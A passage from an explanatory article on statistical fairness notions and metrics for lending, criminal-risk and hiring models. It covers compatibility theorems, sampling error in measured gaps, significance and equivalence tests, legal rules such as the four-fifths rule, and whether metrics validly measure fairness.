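Statistical parity and equalized odds also conflict unless base rates are equal or the model is no better than chance, as Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) show in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. In their mortgage example, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. One classifier satisfies both notions by preselecting 30% of each group, but it is no better than chance because it preselects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't. Statistical parity needs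 no data on true outcomes, which is one reason many legal frameworks rely on it. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking base rates before enforcing it.

Other pairs are compatible. Garg and colleagues show that statistical parity and predictive parity can both hold at unequal base rates if the true positive rates are inversely proportional to the base rates. For example, the bank could approve 50 people in each group, with 40 of the 50 repaying in each case. Selection rates and PPVs would then be equal, but the true positive rates would be 0.67 in group A and 0.80 in group B.

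All these theorems are about notions, and their proofs don't use any fairness metric, so they give no basis for treating a 10-point gap in false positive rates as better or worse than a 10-point gap in PPV.

Checking a model against more notions doesn't produce an overall verdict either. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if two groups' data differ at all, a model that satisfies every criterion on a finite list still violates some criterion not on it. In their setting, a criterion requires some function of people's data to have the same average in both groups. The proof guarantees only that a violated criterion exists, not that anyone has reason to care about it.

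### What survives when equality becomes a limit

The theorems assume exact equality, but few auditors require it. If each metric only has to stay within a limit, the notions become thresholded, and thresholded notions can be compatible even when the exact versions are not. The original model below comes from the worked example, with base rates of 50% and 40%. The adjusted model is an invented alternative for the same people.

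| | Original: A and B | Gap | Adjusted: A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 70% and 70% | 0 | 71.6% and 67.6% | 4.0 |
| False negative rate | 30% and 30% | 0 | 32% and 28% | 4.0 |
| False positive rate | 30% and 20% | 10 | 27% and 23% | 4.0 |
| Selection rate | 50% and 40% | 10 | 47.5% and 42.6% | 4.9 |

If the limit on every gap is 5 points, the adjusted model passes all four tests but satisfies none of the notions exactly. The original model satisfies two notions exactly and fails the tests for the other two. Neither model has the smaller gap on all four metrics, so ranking them requires weighting the metrics.

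Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem. If all three conditions hold to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε) or prediction is nearly perfect, with an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) for people with a positive outcome. The function is

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

When ε is 1%, f(ε) is about 0.105. The COMPAS base rates differ by 12 points, slightly more than that, so reoffenders would need an average score of about 0.9. When ε is 5%, f(ε) is about 0.32, and the theorem rules out nothing for COMPAS. Approximate fairness still requires an approximate version of one of the two special cases, but at a tolerance of 5%, base rates of 50% and 20% count as approximately equal.

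For statistical parity and equalized odds, Smola and Smola give a simpler bound:

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (selection gap + larger error-rate gap) ÷ base-rate gap

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and the error-rate gaps are the differences in these rates between groups. The left side measures how well a decision separates positive from negative cases within a group, from 0 for a random decision to 1 for a perfect one. If base rates differ by 10 points, limits of 5 points on each gap allow a value of 1, so they don't restrict how well the decision can separate cases. Limits of 2 points cap the value at 0.4. If base rates differ by 20 points, the same limits cap it at 0.5 and 0.2, respectively.

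This bound adds gaps from two different notions, and Smola and Smola call the sum "unfairness". The proof justifies the addition only for calculating how much predictive power the limits allow. It doesn't show that a point of one gap is as unfair as a point of the other.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that several notions can be nearly satisfied at the same time. They divided each rate into steps of 1 percentage point and had a program list every combination that kept the gaps between groups in FPR, FNR and PPV within set limits. When no gap was allowed, the program found 3,640 solutions, all with equal base rates. When gaps of up to 10 points were allowed, it found 199,314. With a limit of 5 points, there were many solutions as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points. The paper describes base rate differences of 10 to 15 points as common.

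They also derive a formula for the share of possible FPR and FNR values that can nearly equalise FPR, FNR and accuracy. With limits of 5 points and base rates 20 points apart, the share is 75%. This result is weaker than it seems, because the three equalities can all hold exactly even when base rates differ. For example, a model that is right about 80% of positive cases and 80% of negative cases in both groups has an accuracy of 80% in both, whatever the base rates.

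Bell and colleagues then tested the idea on five real datasets, including Ukrainian exam results, Taiwanese loans and American census data. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a sensitive attribute, they searched for a set of people to select that met all three limits without lowering the PPV below that of an unconstrained selection. They found such a set for 29 of the combinations, though often only when selecting certain numbers of people. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) concludes from such findings that the impossibility theorems often overstate the trade-offs in practice.

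However, the search used people's true outcomes, which a bank or a school doesn't know when it decides. It therefore shows that such a selection is mathematically possible, but not that anyone could train a model to make it. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such models is a separate problem.

The limits could also be very loose. The experiments used ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 instead of the 5-point differences in the analysis. In the data on diabetes risk, 90% of women and 45% of men had a positive outcome, yet the search succeeded when it selected 5% to 10% of people. A selection this small misses most positive cases in both groups, so the ratio of FNRs is almost automatically close to 1. For example, finding 9% of the men with diabetes and 3% of the women with diabetes gives FNRs of 91% and 97%, a ratio of about 1.07. Chouldechova's identity implies that any selection within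 the limits would find women with diabetes at most about a third as often as men with diabetes.

### Metrics that move together

Majumder and colleagues asked whether many fairness metrics measure the same thing. They took 30 metrics from IBM's toolkit, of which 26 evaluate a model's predictions and four evaluate a dataset. Using seven datasets, including COMPAS and German credit records, they trained an ordinary logistic regression model and two models with methods for reducing bias. They repeated this 25 times with different training and test samples, then grouped the metrics whose values tended to rise and fall together.

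The 26 prediction metrics formed seven clusters and the four dataset metrics formed three. The largest cluster contained eight metrics, including the differences in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. On four of the seven datasets, all eight metrics had the same result for the ordinary model, either "fair" or "unfair". Majumder and colleagues recommend deciding what type of fairness is desirable and then testing one metric per cluster.

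But the largest cluster combines statistical parity with equalized odds, which conflict when base rates differ. An equation that Smola and Smola use in their proof helps to explain why these metrics move together. Taking each gap as group A's rate minus group B's,

selection gap = p_A × TPR gap + (1 − p_A) × FPR gap + base-rate gap × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

For the lending model, the selection gap is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.10. Within one dataset the base rates hardly change, so when the gaps in true and false positive rates grow, the selection gap usually grows too. The last term, 0.10 × 0.60, remains even when the gaps in true and false positive rates are both 0.

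Suppose that in each of several models, the gap in true positive rates equals the gap in false positive rates. This shared gap ranges from 0 to 10 points across the models, and the last term is always 6 points. The selection gap then ranges from 6 to 16 points and correlates perfectly with the shared gap. Yet the model that satisfies equalized odds has a selection gap of 6 points, so no model satisfies both notions. Correlation measures how the metrics change together, not whether they reach the perfect values that their notions require.

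The clustering also ignores the sign of a correlation, so it would treat two metrics that always moved in opposite directions as similar. It can also separate metrics of the same notion. The toolkit has two averages of the gaps in true and false positive rates, one that keeps the signs of the gaps and one that uses their absolute values. Both are meant to measure equalized odds, but they ended up in different clusters.

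Majumder and colleagues' own results show what a metric from a single cluster can miss. On the COMPAS data, they applied reweighing, a method that gives some training examples more influence than others. These are the median gaps in percentage points, ignoring their direction:

| Gap | Before reweighing | After reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 27.3 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 18.6 | 1.4 |
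| Selection rate | 26.4 | 4.9 |
| False discovery rate | 4.0 | 13.8 |

The false discovery rate is 1 − PPV, so its gap is a metric of predictive parity. Under the toolkit's 10-point limit, the model first failed equalized odds and passed predictive parity, then did the reverse. Testing one metric per cluster would have revealed this, because the false discovery rate is in a different cluster from the other three metrics.

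Correlations like these can help an auditor guess one metric from another while the population stays the same. If the bank starts lending in a region where the groups' base rates differ more, the last term of the equation grows, and a small gap in error rates no longer indicates a small gap in selection rates.

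## When does a measured number show that a notion is satisfied?

Suppose a lending model approves exactly half of the applicants in each of two large groups, so it satisfies statistical parity. An auditor who doesn't know this draws a random sample of 100 people from each group. The sample from group A might contain 53 approvals and the sample from group B 46, a gap of 7 percentage points. The two rates are equal in only about 6% of such pairs of samples, so an auditor who required a gap of 0 would almost always fail a model that satisfies the notion.

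The standard error measures how much the gap typically varies from one pair of samples to the next:

SE = √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B]

Here p is a group's approval rate and n is the number of people sampled from it. In the example, the standard error is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100), or about 7 points. Gaps favouring A and gaps favouring B are equally likely, so they average out to 0 over many samples. But many metrics use only the size of the gap, and the average size is about 5.6 points.

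Allowing a small gap helps only partly. With a limit of 5 points, this model would still fail in about 44% of samples, and a model that approves 55% of one group and 45% of the other, a true gap of 10 points, would pass in about a quarter of samples. An exact metric doesn't solve the problem either. If it is 0 for the whole population, the notion holds, but a value of 0 in a sample doesn't guarantee that the notion holds beyond that sample.

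The bank can check whether it approved last year's applicants at equal rates by counting them all, with no sampling error. But if it wants to know how the model will treat future applicants, last year's applicants are a sample.

### Why measured gaps are too large on average

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is wrong on average, which is a separate matter from unfairness. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that common metrics for comparing many groups are biased upwards. Sampling error pushes some groups' rates up and others down, and a metric that ignores direction counts both as disparity. When the true gap between two groups is large, most of these errors cancel out, because a gap of 20 points is as likely to be measured as 13 as it is to be measured as 27. The bias is therefore worst for models that satisfy the notion or nearly do.

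Another problem with the difference between the highest and lowest rates is that it selects the two groups with the most extreme results. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, for a model that approves exactly half of every group.

| Number of groups | 100 people sampled per group | 1,000 people sampled in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
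| 20 | 18.7 | 26.4 |

The gap grows in the middle column because more groups mean more chances of an extreme rate. It grows faster in the last column because the groups also get smaller.

The variance behaves differently. Lum and colleagues prove that, on average,

measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' rates

The last term grows when groups shrink, but adding more groups of the same size doesn't change it. In one of their simulations, a model is right 80% of the time for each of 100 groups, with 50 people per group. The true variance is 0, but the measured variance averages 0.0032, which corresponds to a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points.

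They also simulated 5,000 people split equally into 5 to 150 groups. All six metrics they tested overstated the disparity, by more as the number of groups rose. They caution that this pattern depends on the groups being the same size, since a few groups of very unequal size can produce more bias than many equal ones.

This bias can mislead a developer who compares disparities by age and by language. With 15 age groups and 40 languages, the model may seem to treat languages more unequally even if the true spread is the same. The developer might then reduce the model's accuracy to fix a disparity that doesn't exist.

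Lum and colleagues correct the variance by estimating the sampling variance and subtracting it, replacing any negative result with 0. Analysts often estimate the uncertainty of the result by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the original one. This adds a second round of sampling error, so they have to subtract more. In simulations where every group had the same true accuracy, the 95% intervals never contained the true variance of 0 without this second correction, but contained it more than 99% of the time with it.

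The correction also changed the result on the Adult census data. The uncorrected intervals indicated that true positive rates differed between racial groups and between age groups. The corrected intervals included 0, so the differences might have been due to chance. The smallest of the eight age groups made up only 0.1% of the test data.

### Testing whether a gap is real

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose replacing fixed limits with a statistical test in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. Ferrara later included the method in a doctoral thesis, arguing that fixed limits raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. The test assumes that a group's selection rate equals everyone else's, then checks whether the data are hard to reconcile with that assumption.

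For large groups, they use a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error. At the usual 5% significance level, the auditor rejects the assumption of equal rates if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For the lending model's approval rates of 60% and 50%, the result is 1.4 with 100 people per group, which is not enough to reject equal rates, and 4.5 with 1,000, which is.

The Wald test can be badly wrong for small groups because it estimates uncertainty from the sample itself. If a group has two members and the model refuses both, the formula treats the group's approval rate as exactly 0, with no uncertainty. For one group of two people in the Adult data, the resulting 95% interval for the gap ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for so few people.

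Ferrara and colleagues therefore use the Wald test only if there are at least 30 positive and 30 negative decisions both inside and outside the group. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test, which starts with every combination of rates equally plausible, updates those plausibilities with the observed counts, and uses the result to simulate many possible values of the gap. The auditor rejects equality if 0 lies outside the middle 95% of these values. For the same group of two, this interval runs from −19.0 to 48.8 points, which better reflects how uncertain the gap is.

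They also calculate the smallest disparity that the test can detect. For a group of 10 people, this depends on how often the model refuses people overall:

| Overall refusal rate | Refusals needed among the 10 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 |
| 40% | 8 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | Not detectable, even if the model refuses all 10 |

At an overall refusal rate of 90%, the test cannot detect that the model disadvantages the group if the group has fewer than 35 members, even if the model refuses all of them. Ferrara and colleagues call the range of group sizes below such a minimum the "no-power" zone.

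They compared the test with a fixed limit of 10 points, using classifiers trained on the COMPAS and Adult data, with 20 random train-test splits. For one small group in COMPAS, the gap exceeded the limit in about half of the splits, while the test gave the same result in all of them. In the Adult data, the test detected a gap within the limit for a large group. They found no limit on the gap weighted by group size that would reproduce the test's decisions. The methods disagree, but these results don't show which one is right because nobody knows the true gaps in these populations.

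The procedure tests each group separately and does not adjust for the number of groups, so false alarms become more likely as more groups are tested. If an auditor tests 40 groups at the 5% level, a model that satisfies statistical parity for all of them will produce about two false alarms on average.

A more basic problem is that Ferrara and colleagues define a violation of statistical parity as a rejection by the test, which makes the verdict depend on the sample size. With a million people per group, a gap of 0.14 percentage points would be a violation, while with 100 per group a gap of 13 points would not. But whether a model satisfies statistical parity depends only on the model, the population and the groups. It makes more sense to treat a rejection as evidence of a violation than as its definition.

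### Failing to find a gap and showing that it is small

One group in the Adult data contained 12 men over 65 of Asian or Pacific Islander background. The Bayesian interval for their gap ran from −17.6 to 17.6 points, so the test did not reject equality. An auditor could truthfully report "no significant violation", but the data are also compatible with a gap of 17 points in either direction.

Showing that a gap is small requires a different test, called an equivalence test. The auditor first chooses a limit, then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within it. The table uses a limit of 5 percentage points and approval rates close to 50%.

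| People per group | Measured gap | 95% interval | Evidence of a gap? | Evidence that it is under 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −14 to 14 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.6 to 14.4 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 0 | −1.4 to 1.4 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.6 to 3.4 | Yes | Yes |

The first row shows that even identical rates are weak evidence when the sample is small. Even if the measured gap were exactly 0, the auditor would need at least 769 people per group to show that the true gap is under 5 points. (Equivalence tests usually use a 90% interval, which lowers the number to 542.) In the last row, the model almost certainly fails statistical parity but meets the thresholded notion that allows a gap of 5 points.

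The interval has some width however large the sample is, so it always includes gaps other than 0. A sample can therefore give strong evidence that a model violates statistical parity, but it can never show that the model satisfies it exactly. At best, it can show that the model satisfies a version that allows gaps up to a set threshold.

The two tests also place the burden of proof differently. In an ordinary test, the default assumption is that the rates are equal, so a bank with little data will usually pass. The same bank will fail an equivalence test, where the default assumption is that the gap is too large, until it collects more data. The equivalence test therefore gives the bank a reason to gather data on minorities, but no bank could use it to clear a model for a group of 12 people.

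### What "satisfied" meant for German credit data

Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, applied a list of 20 fairness definitions to one example. They trained a logistic regression model on records of 1,000 German loan applicants and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. They judged that the model satisfied six definitions, partly satisfied two and failed eight. They gave no verdict on the other four, which require assumptions about what causes what. These are some of the results:

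| Notion | Men | Women | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 0.81 | 0.75 | Fails |
| Conditional statistical parity | 0.46 | 0.49 | Satisfied |
| Predictive parity | 0.73 | 0.74 | Satisfied |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.70 | 0.55 | Fails |
| Equality of opportunity | 0.86 | 0.86 | Satisfied |
| Equal overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.71 | Satisfied |

Verma and Rubin never state how large a gap they allow. They call gaps of 1 and 3 points "minor" and accept them "for practical purposes", but they treat a gap of 6 points as a failure. Any limit between 3 and 6 points would give the verdicts in the table. However, they also judge the model calibrated for scores above 0.5, although among people with a score of 0.9, 80% of men and 90% of women had good credit, a gap of 10 points. They were therefore applying thresholded notions without fixing the threshold. Under a limit of 2 points,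 the model would have failed two of the definitions that it passed in the table.

They also ignore sampling error. The dataset includes only 142 men and 310 women in the categories they compared. The standard error of the gap in approval rates is about 4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 14. The false positive rates are based on only the 45 men and 109 women whose credit was actually bad, and the interval for that gap runs from about −1 to 31. Both intervals include zero, so neither failure is statistically significant at the 5% level. The passes are no more certain. The true positive rates were identical, but the data are compatible with a gap of up to 8 points in either direction.

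Some other definitions require different evidence. "Causal discrimination" requires that changing only an applicant's gender never change the decision. Verma and Rubin tested this by creating a copy of each applicant with the opposite gender, and the decision changed in 8.8% of cases. A single changed decision shows that the model violates the definition, whatever the sample size.

"Fairness through unawareness" requires only that the model not use gender, which an auditor can check by looking at its inputs. Verma and Rubin retrained the model without gender and repeated the test with opposite-gender copies. No decisions changed, because the model no longer had gender as an input. They took this to show that no other feature was acting as a proxy for gender, but the result would have been the same if another feature had been a perfect proxy.

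### Testing whether two models differ

A bank considering a new model may care less about whether the model's gap is 0 than about whether it is smaller than the old model's. A common mistake is to test each model's gap separately. With 100 people per group, a gap of 15 points would be significant and a gap of 12 would not, but the 3-point difference between the models could easily be due to chance.

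Chouldechova and G'Sell (2017), in *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?*, test the difference directly. For false positive rates (FPR), they calculate

Δ = (FPR gap of the new model) − (FPR gap of the old model)

where each gap is one group's rate minus the other's. If both models judge the same people, anyone they classify in the same way cancels out, and only their disagreements matter. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people whose true outcome is negative. In group A, the new model wrongly flags 60 people whom the old one cleared, and clears 20 whom the old one flagged. In group B, it flags 20 more and clears 30. The false positive rate rises by 4 points in group A and falls by 1 point in group B, so Δ is 5 points. The standard error is about 1 point. If an auditor had tested the two models on different people, it would have been almost 3 points at false positive rates of around 30%,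 and the same difference would not have been significant.

Chouldechova and G'Sell keep the sign of each gap. Suppose the old model's false positive rate is 5 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and the new model's is 5 points higher for white defendants. Comparing the signed gaps gives a Δ of −10 points, whereas comparing their absolute values would show no change, even though the disadvantage has moved from one group to the other.

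The sign of Δ shows who gains, but Δ alone can't show which model is closer to satisfying the notion. A change from 5 to −5 and a change from 10 to 0 both give −10, but only the second ends at equal rates. An auditor who wants to know both needs the two signed gaps as well as their difference.

They used the method to compare COMPAS with a simple rule based on a defendant's number of prior offences. Among 6,150 defendants, COMPAS was right 66% of the time and the simple rule 64%, but their predictions differed for 32% of the defendants. A program searched for subgroups in which the racial gap in false positive rates differed between COMPAS and the simple rule, using a stricter significance level to allow for the number of tests. It found seven, including young men, among whom the gap was large for COMPAS and close to 0 for the simple rule.

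The program then discards differences that are statistically significant but too small to matter. In a second example, on hypothetical lending, large samples made differences of 0.001 and 0.006 statistically significant, but Chouldechova and G'Sell merged the subgroups involved. The significance test doesn't determine which differences are too small to matter, so someone has to judge that.

### Limits in law

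The best-known legal limit is the American four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines on hiring. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate for any group that is less than 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule limits the ratio of the two rates, although Ferrara and colleagues describe it as a limit of 0.2 on their difference.

Sampling error can push a ratio below 0.80 even when an employer's test selects two groups at the same underlying rate. With 100 applicants per group, this happens in about 11% of samples if the test selects half of each group, and in about 59% if it selects 10%. The guidelines allow for this, so a ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.80 may still count if the difference is significant "in both statistical and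 practical terms".

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to how computer scientists turned this rule into a metric called "disparate impact". In American law, disparate impact is a form of discrimination in which a practice harms a protected group, and it can be established without proving intent. The person bringing the case has to choose a relevant population for comparison, present statistical evidence and link the disparity to a particular practice. The employer can then argue that the practice is necessary for the business, and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists can also matter.

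According to Watkins and colleagues, a ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and courts give more weight to significance tests. For example, pass rates of 99% and 98% have a ratio of 0.99, but with 10,000 people in each group the difference is nearly six times its standard error. Significance tests can also give conflicting results. In a 2016 case against San Francisco, one expert used Fisher's exact test and found no significant disparity, while the other used a chi-squared test and found one.

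The metric also differs from the rule it came from. A 2015 paper that introduced the metric compared the protected group with the majority group, whereas the guidelines use the group with the highest rate. The paper also treated a low ratio as the definition of disparate impact rather than as evidence of it, and dropped the restriction to employment. Watkins and colleagues examined seven software tools for measuring fairness and found that six suggested an 80% limit. One of them, Aequitas, also applied the limit to other metrics, such as the ratio of false positive rates, a use that nothing in the guidelines supports.

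The rule's official status is in doubt because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the agenda is only a statement of intentions and does not change existing law. The guidelines were never binding legislation. The EEOC says that under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, it can issue binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title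 VII in 1991, so rescinding the guidelines would not abolish the legal claim.

Other federal agencies are retreating from such cases. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission announced that it would no longer pursue discrimination cases based on disparate impact. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. The agency objects to treating unequal outcomes as discrimination at all, so a better limit or a larger sample would not answer its objection.

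New York City's Local Law 144 requires a metric but sets no passing value. Employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor calculate an "impact ratio" for each group and publish the results. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has met the audit requirement, though it may still face a claim under other discrimination laws. The city's rules also require employers to publish the selection rates and the number of candidates in each group, so readers can estimate the sampling error. Auditors may leave out the ratio for groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

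The European Union's AI Act sets no numerical limit either, and it doesn't specify a fairness notion, metric or sample size. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the technical standards that support the Act, and their programme includes one on managing bias.

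## Is satisfying a fairness notion the same as being fair?

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out in *Measuring the right thing* (2025) that filling job vacancies by lottery could satisfy statistical parity but would feel far from fair. A lottery would also satisfy equalized odds, because an applicant's ability has no effect on the draw. Well-qualified applicants could still object that the employer never considered their merits.

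Satisfying those two notions is therefore not enough to make a procedure fair. Whether it is necessary is disputed, and the answer depends partly on how a notion relates to fairness itself.

### Fairness as an unobservable construct

Social scientists use the word "construct" for something they can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, and must infer from things they can observe, such as income. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that fairness is also a construct. They treat statistical parity as an operationalization of fairness, meaning a way to make it measurable. On this view, the notion of statistical parity is part of measuring fairness, just as the gap in selection rates is.

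Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the user guide to a Python package for assessing models, uses both pictures on one page. It first gives demographic parity, its name for statistical parity, as an example of a "measurement model" for fairness. Later, demographic parity is a "parity constraint", and "disparity metrics" show how far a model is from satisfying it. The two passages conflict only if there are just two levels. They fit together once fairness has a level of its own above the notion:

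| Level | Example | Jacobs and Wallach's term |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concept | Fairness | Construct |
| Interpretation of the concept | Everyone who would repay should have the same chance of a loan | Theoretical understanding |
| Notion | True positive rates are equal | Operationalization |
| Metric | Difference between the true positive rates | Operationalization |
| Value | 0 | Measurement |

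The notion is then itself a crude measure of fairness with only two values, much as a pass-or-fail grade is a crude measure of what a student knows.

A proof can show whether a metric is exact for its notion, but not whether statistical parity captures fairness in lending. Social scientists approach that second kind of question by asking whether a measure is reliable and valid.

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when what it measures hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much. Fairness metrics calculated from small samples are unreliable in the same way.

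A measure is valid if it captures the construct it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity. The table applies them to one measure of how fair a bank's lending is, the gap in approval rates.

| Aspect | Question | For the gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A bank that refuses everyone in one group should have a large gap |
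| Content validity | Does the measure cover everything relevant, and nothing else? | It leaves out who would repay and how the bank reached its decisions |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures already known to be valid? | There is no agreed measure of fairness to compare it with |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other construct? | A perfect predictor has a gap equal to the difference in base rates |
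| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't use? | It might predict which banks lose discrimination cases |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already believe about the construct? | It should shrink when a bank drops a discriminatory rule |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | A bank could close the gap by approving people at random |

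Validity is a matter of degree. The approval gap does reasonably well on some of these tests and badly on content validity.

The true outcome, Y, raises the same problem. Some American health systems used models to choose patients for extra care, and these models treated a patient's future costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally ill white patients. In one such model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Such a model could be perfectly calibrated for costs in both groups and still underestimate the needs of Black patients. Similarly, COMPAS counts an arrest as reoffending, so an equalized odds test compares its error rates for predicting arrests, not crimes.

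Fairness is harder to measure than medical need because people disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach argue that ProPublica and Northpointe operationalized different understandings of fairness, so their dispute was about values, even though both sides argued it with statistics. When people share an understanding of fairness and disagree only about how best to measure it, their dispute is instead about the assumptions behind the measurement. Choosing a metric can still involve a value judgement, as choosing a notion does, for example when deciding between a difference and a ratio. Jacobs and Wallach add in a footnote that values play a role in measurement too.

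They also doubt that comparisons of rates can capture every understanding of fairness. They estimate that such comparisons could operationalize at most one or two of the four understandings of equal opportunity that the philosopher Richard Arneson distinguishes. Fairlearn's guide similarly warns that group metrics do not account for the fairness of procedures, and that some situations may have no suitable metric.

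### From a concept to a metric

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose a way to justify a choice of metric. They distinguish a concept, such as fairness, from a conception, which is a specific interpretation of it. The designer first asks what the concept is for. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that fairness exists to guide how people deal with one another and to promote harmony and trust. The designer then chooses the conception that best serves this purpose in the given setting and looks for measurable features that correspond to it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use "metric" for both conditions and numbers. Separating the two adds a step to their method, which then goes from concept to conception to notion (the condition) to metric (the number).

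Their main example, from earlier work by Buijsman, is a bank that has to choose between equal approval rates and equal error rates. The conception comes from John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities should be "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society". Under this conception, the bank should consider how its decisions affect the finances of the worst-off group. Simulation studies indicate that the most damaging outcome for an applicant is a loan they can't repay, because a default leaves them worse off than a refusal. When a simulated bank equalised its approval rates, it gave disadvantaged groups many such loans, and in a substantial number of runs the harm exceeded the benefit of easier credit. Buijsman therefore selects the notion of equal false positive rates, where a false positive, in the report's terms, is an unaffordable loan.

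The argument gives a reason for choosing this notion over others, which an unexplained list of metrics does not. But Rawls's principle concerns how well off the worst-off group is, not whether its rate equals another group's, and equalising the rates can leave that group worse off. In the lending example, the false positive rate is 0.30 in group A and 0.20 in group B. If group B is the poorer one, the bank could equalise the rates by approving five more people in group B who will default, which raises the group's rate from 10/50 to 15/50. The model would then satisfy the notion, but five more people in the poorer group would be in financial trouble.

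Buijsman and Veluwenkamp partly anticipate this. They want false positive rates to be low as well as equal, and think it very likely that equalising them also serves the worst-off group. If it doesn't, they say the bank should maximise that group's financial position directly, which is a form of maximin. Equal false positive rates are therefore a convenient proxy for what the conception requires.

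The example also skips the first step. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that the original argument relies on the influence of Rawls's conception without defending it. Someone who thinks a bank owes equal treatment to equally creditworthy applicants would start from a different conception and arrive at a different notion.

The same conception of fairness can lead to different notions in different settings. In medical diagnosis, a missed illness may be the most harmful error, which would be a reason to equalise false negative rates. In hiring, Rawls gives priority to fair equality of opportunity, which Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take to require that a candidate's social background have no causal effect on their chances.

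Their second example, from Joachim Baumann and Michele Loi, concerns insurance. Suppose one group's members claim an average of $600 a year and another's claim $400. Under "risk solidarity", everyone shares the risks equally, so both groups should pay $500. Some countries run health insurance this way. Under "chance solidarity", which suits car insurance, only people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck. People who pay the same premium should then have the same expected claims regardless of group, which is a form of sufficiency. A $200 gap in average premiums falls short of fairness under risk solidarity but is exactly what chance solidarity requires. Auditors can't tell from the gap alone which conception applies, so Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend that they state the one they are using and their reasons for it.

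### Bias scores without a stated notion

Developers can also skip the notion altogether and publish only a number. Suppose a company uses one language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to rate another model's answers for "bias" on a scale from 0 to 10. It reports the average as a bias score. Two chatbots, each tested on equal numbers of answers about men and women, could have the same score for different reasons:

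| | Average rating, answers about men | Average rating, answers about women | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second chatbot | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the notion is that answers about men and women should be equally free of bias, the first chatbot satisfies it and the second misses it by 4 points. If the notion is that no answer should contain a stereotype, both chatbots presumably fail, and the average may be a reasonable measure of how badly. Without a stated notion, the score has no definite perfect value, and it doesn't meet the Fairness Metrics Ontology's definition, under which a fairness metric must measure a fairness notion.

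The tests from measurement theory still apply, but the company can run only some of them. It can check reliability by having the same answers rated again, but it can't check content validity until it says what "bias" covers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine language models as judges, where the rating model is a further source of error. If the model rated any answer that mentioned discrimination worse, for example, the score would partly measure the topic of the answers.

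Fairlearn avoids the word "bias" when describing its own tools because it defines unfairness by harm to people rather than by causes such as societal prejudice. A score described as "the share of answers that repeat a stereotype about women" would be less impressive than a general bias score, but readers would know that 0 meant no answers repeated such a stereotype.

### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that almost none of the standard notions is necessary for fairness. Hedden describes a prediction that is obviously fair, then checks which notions it violates.

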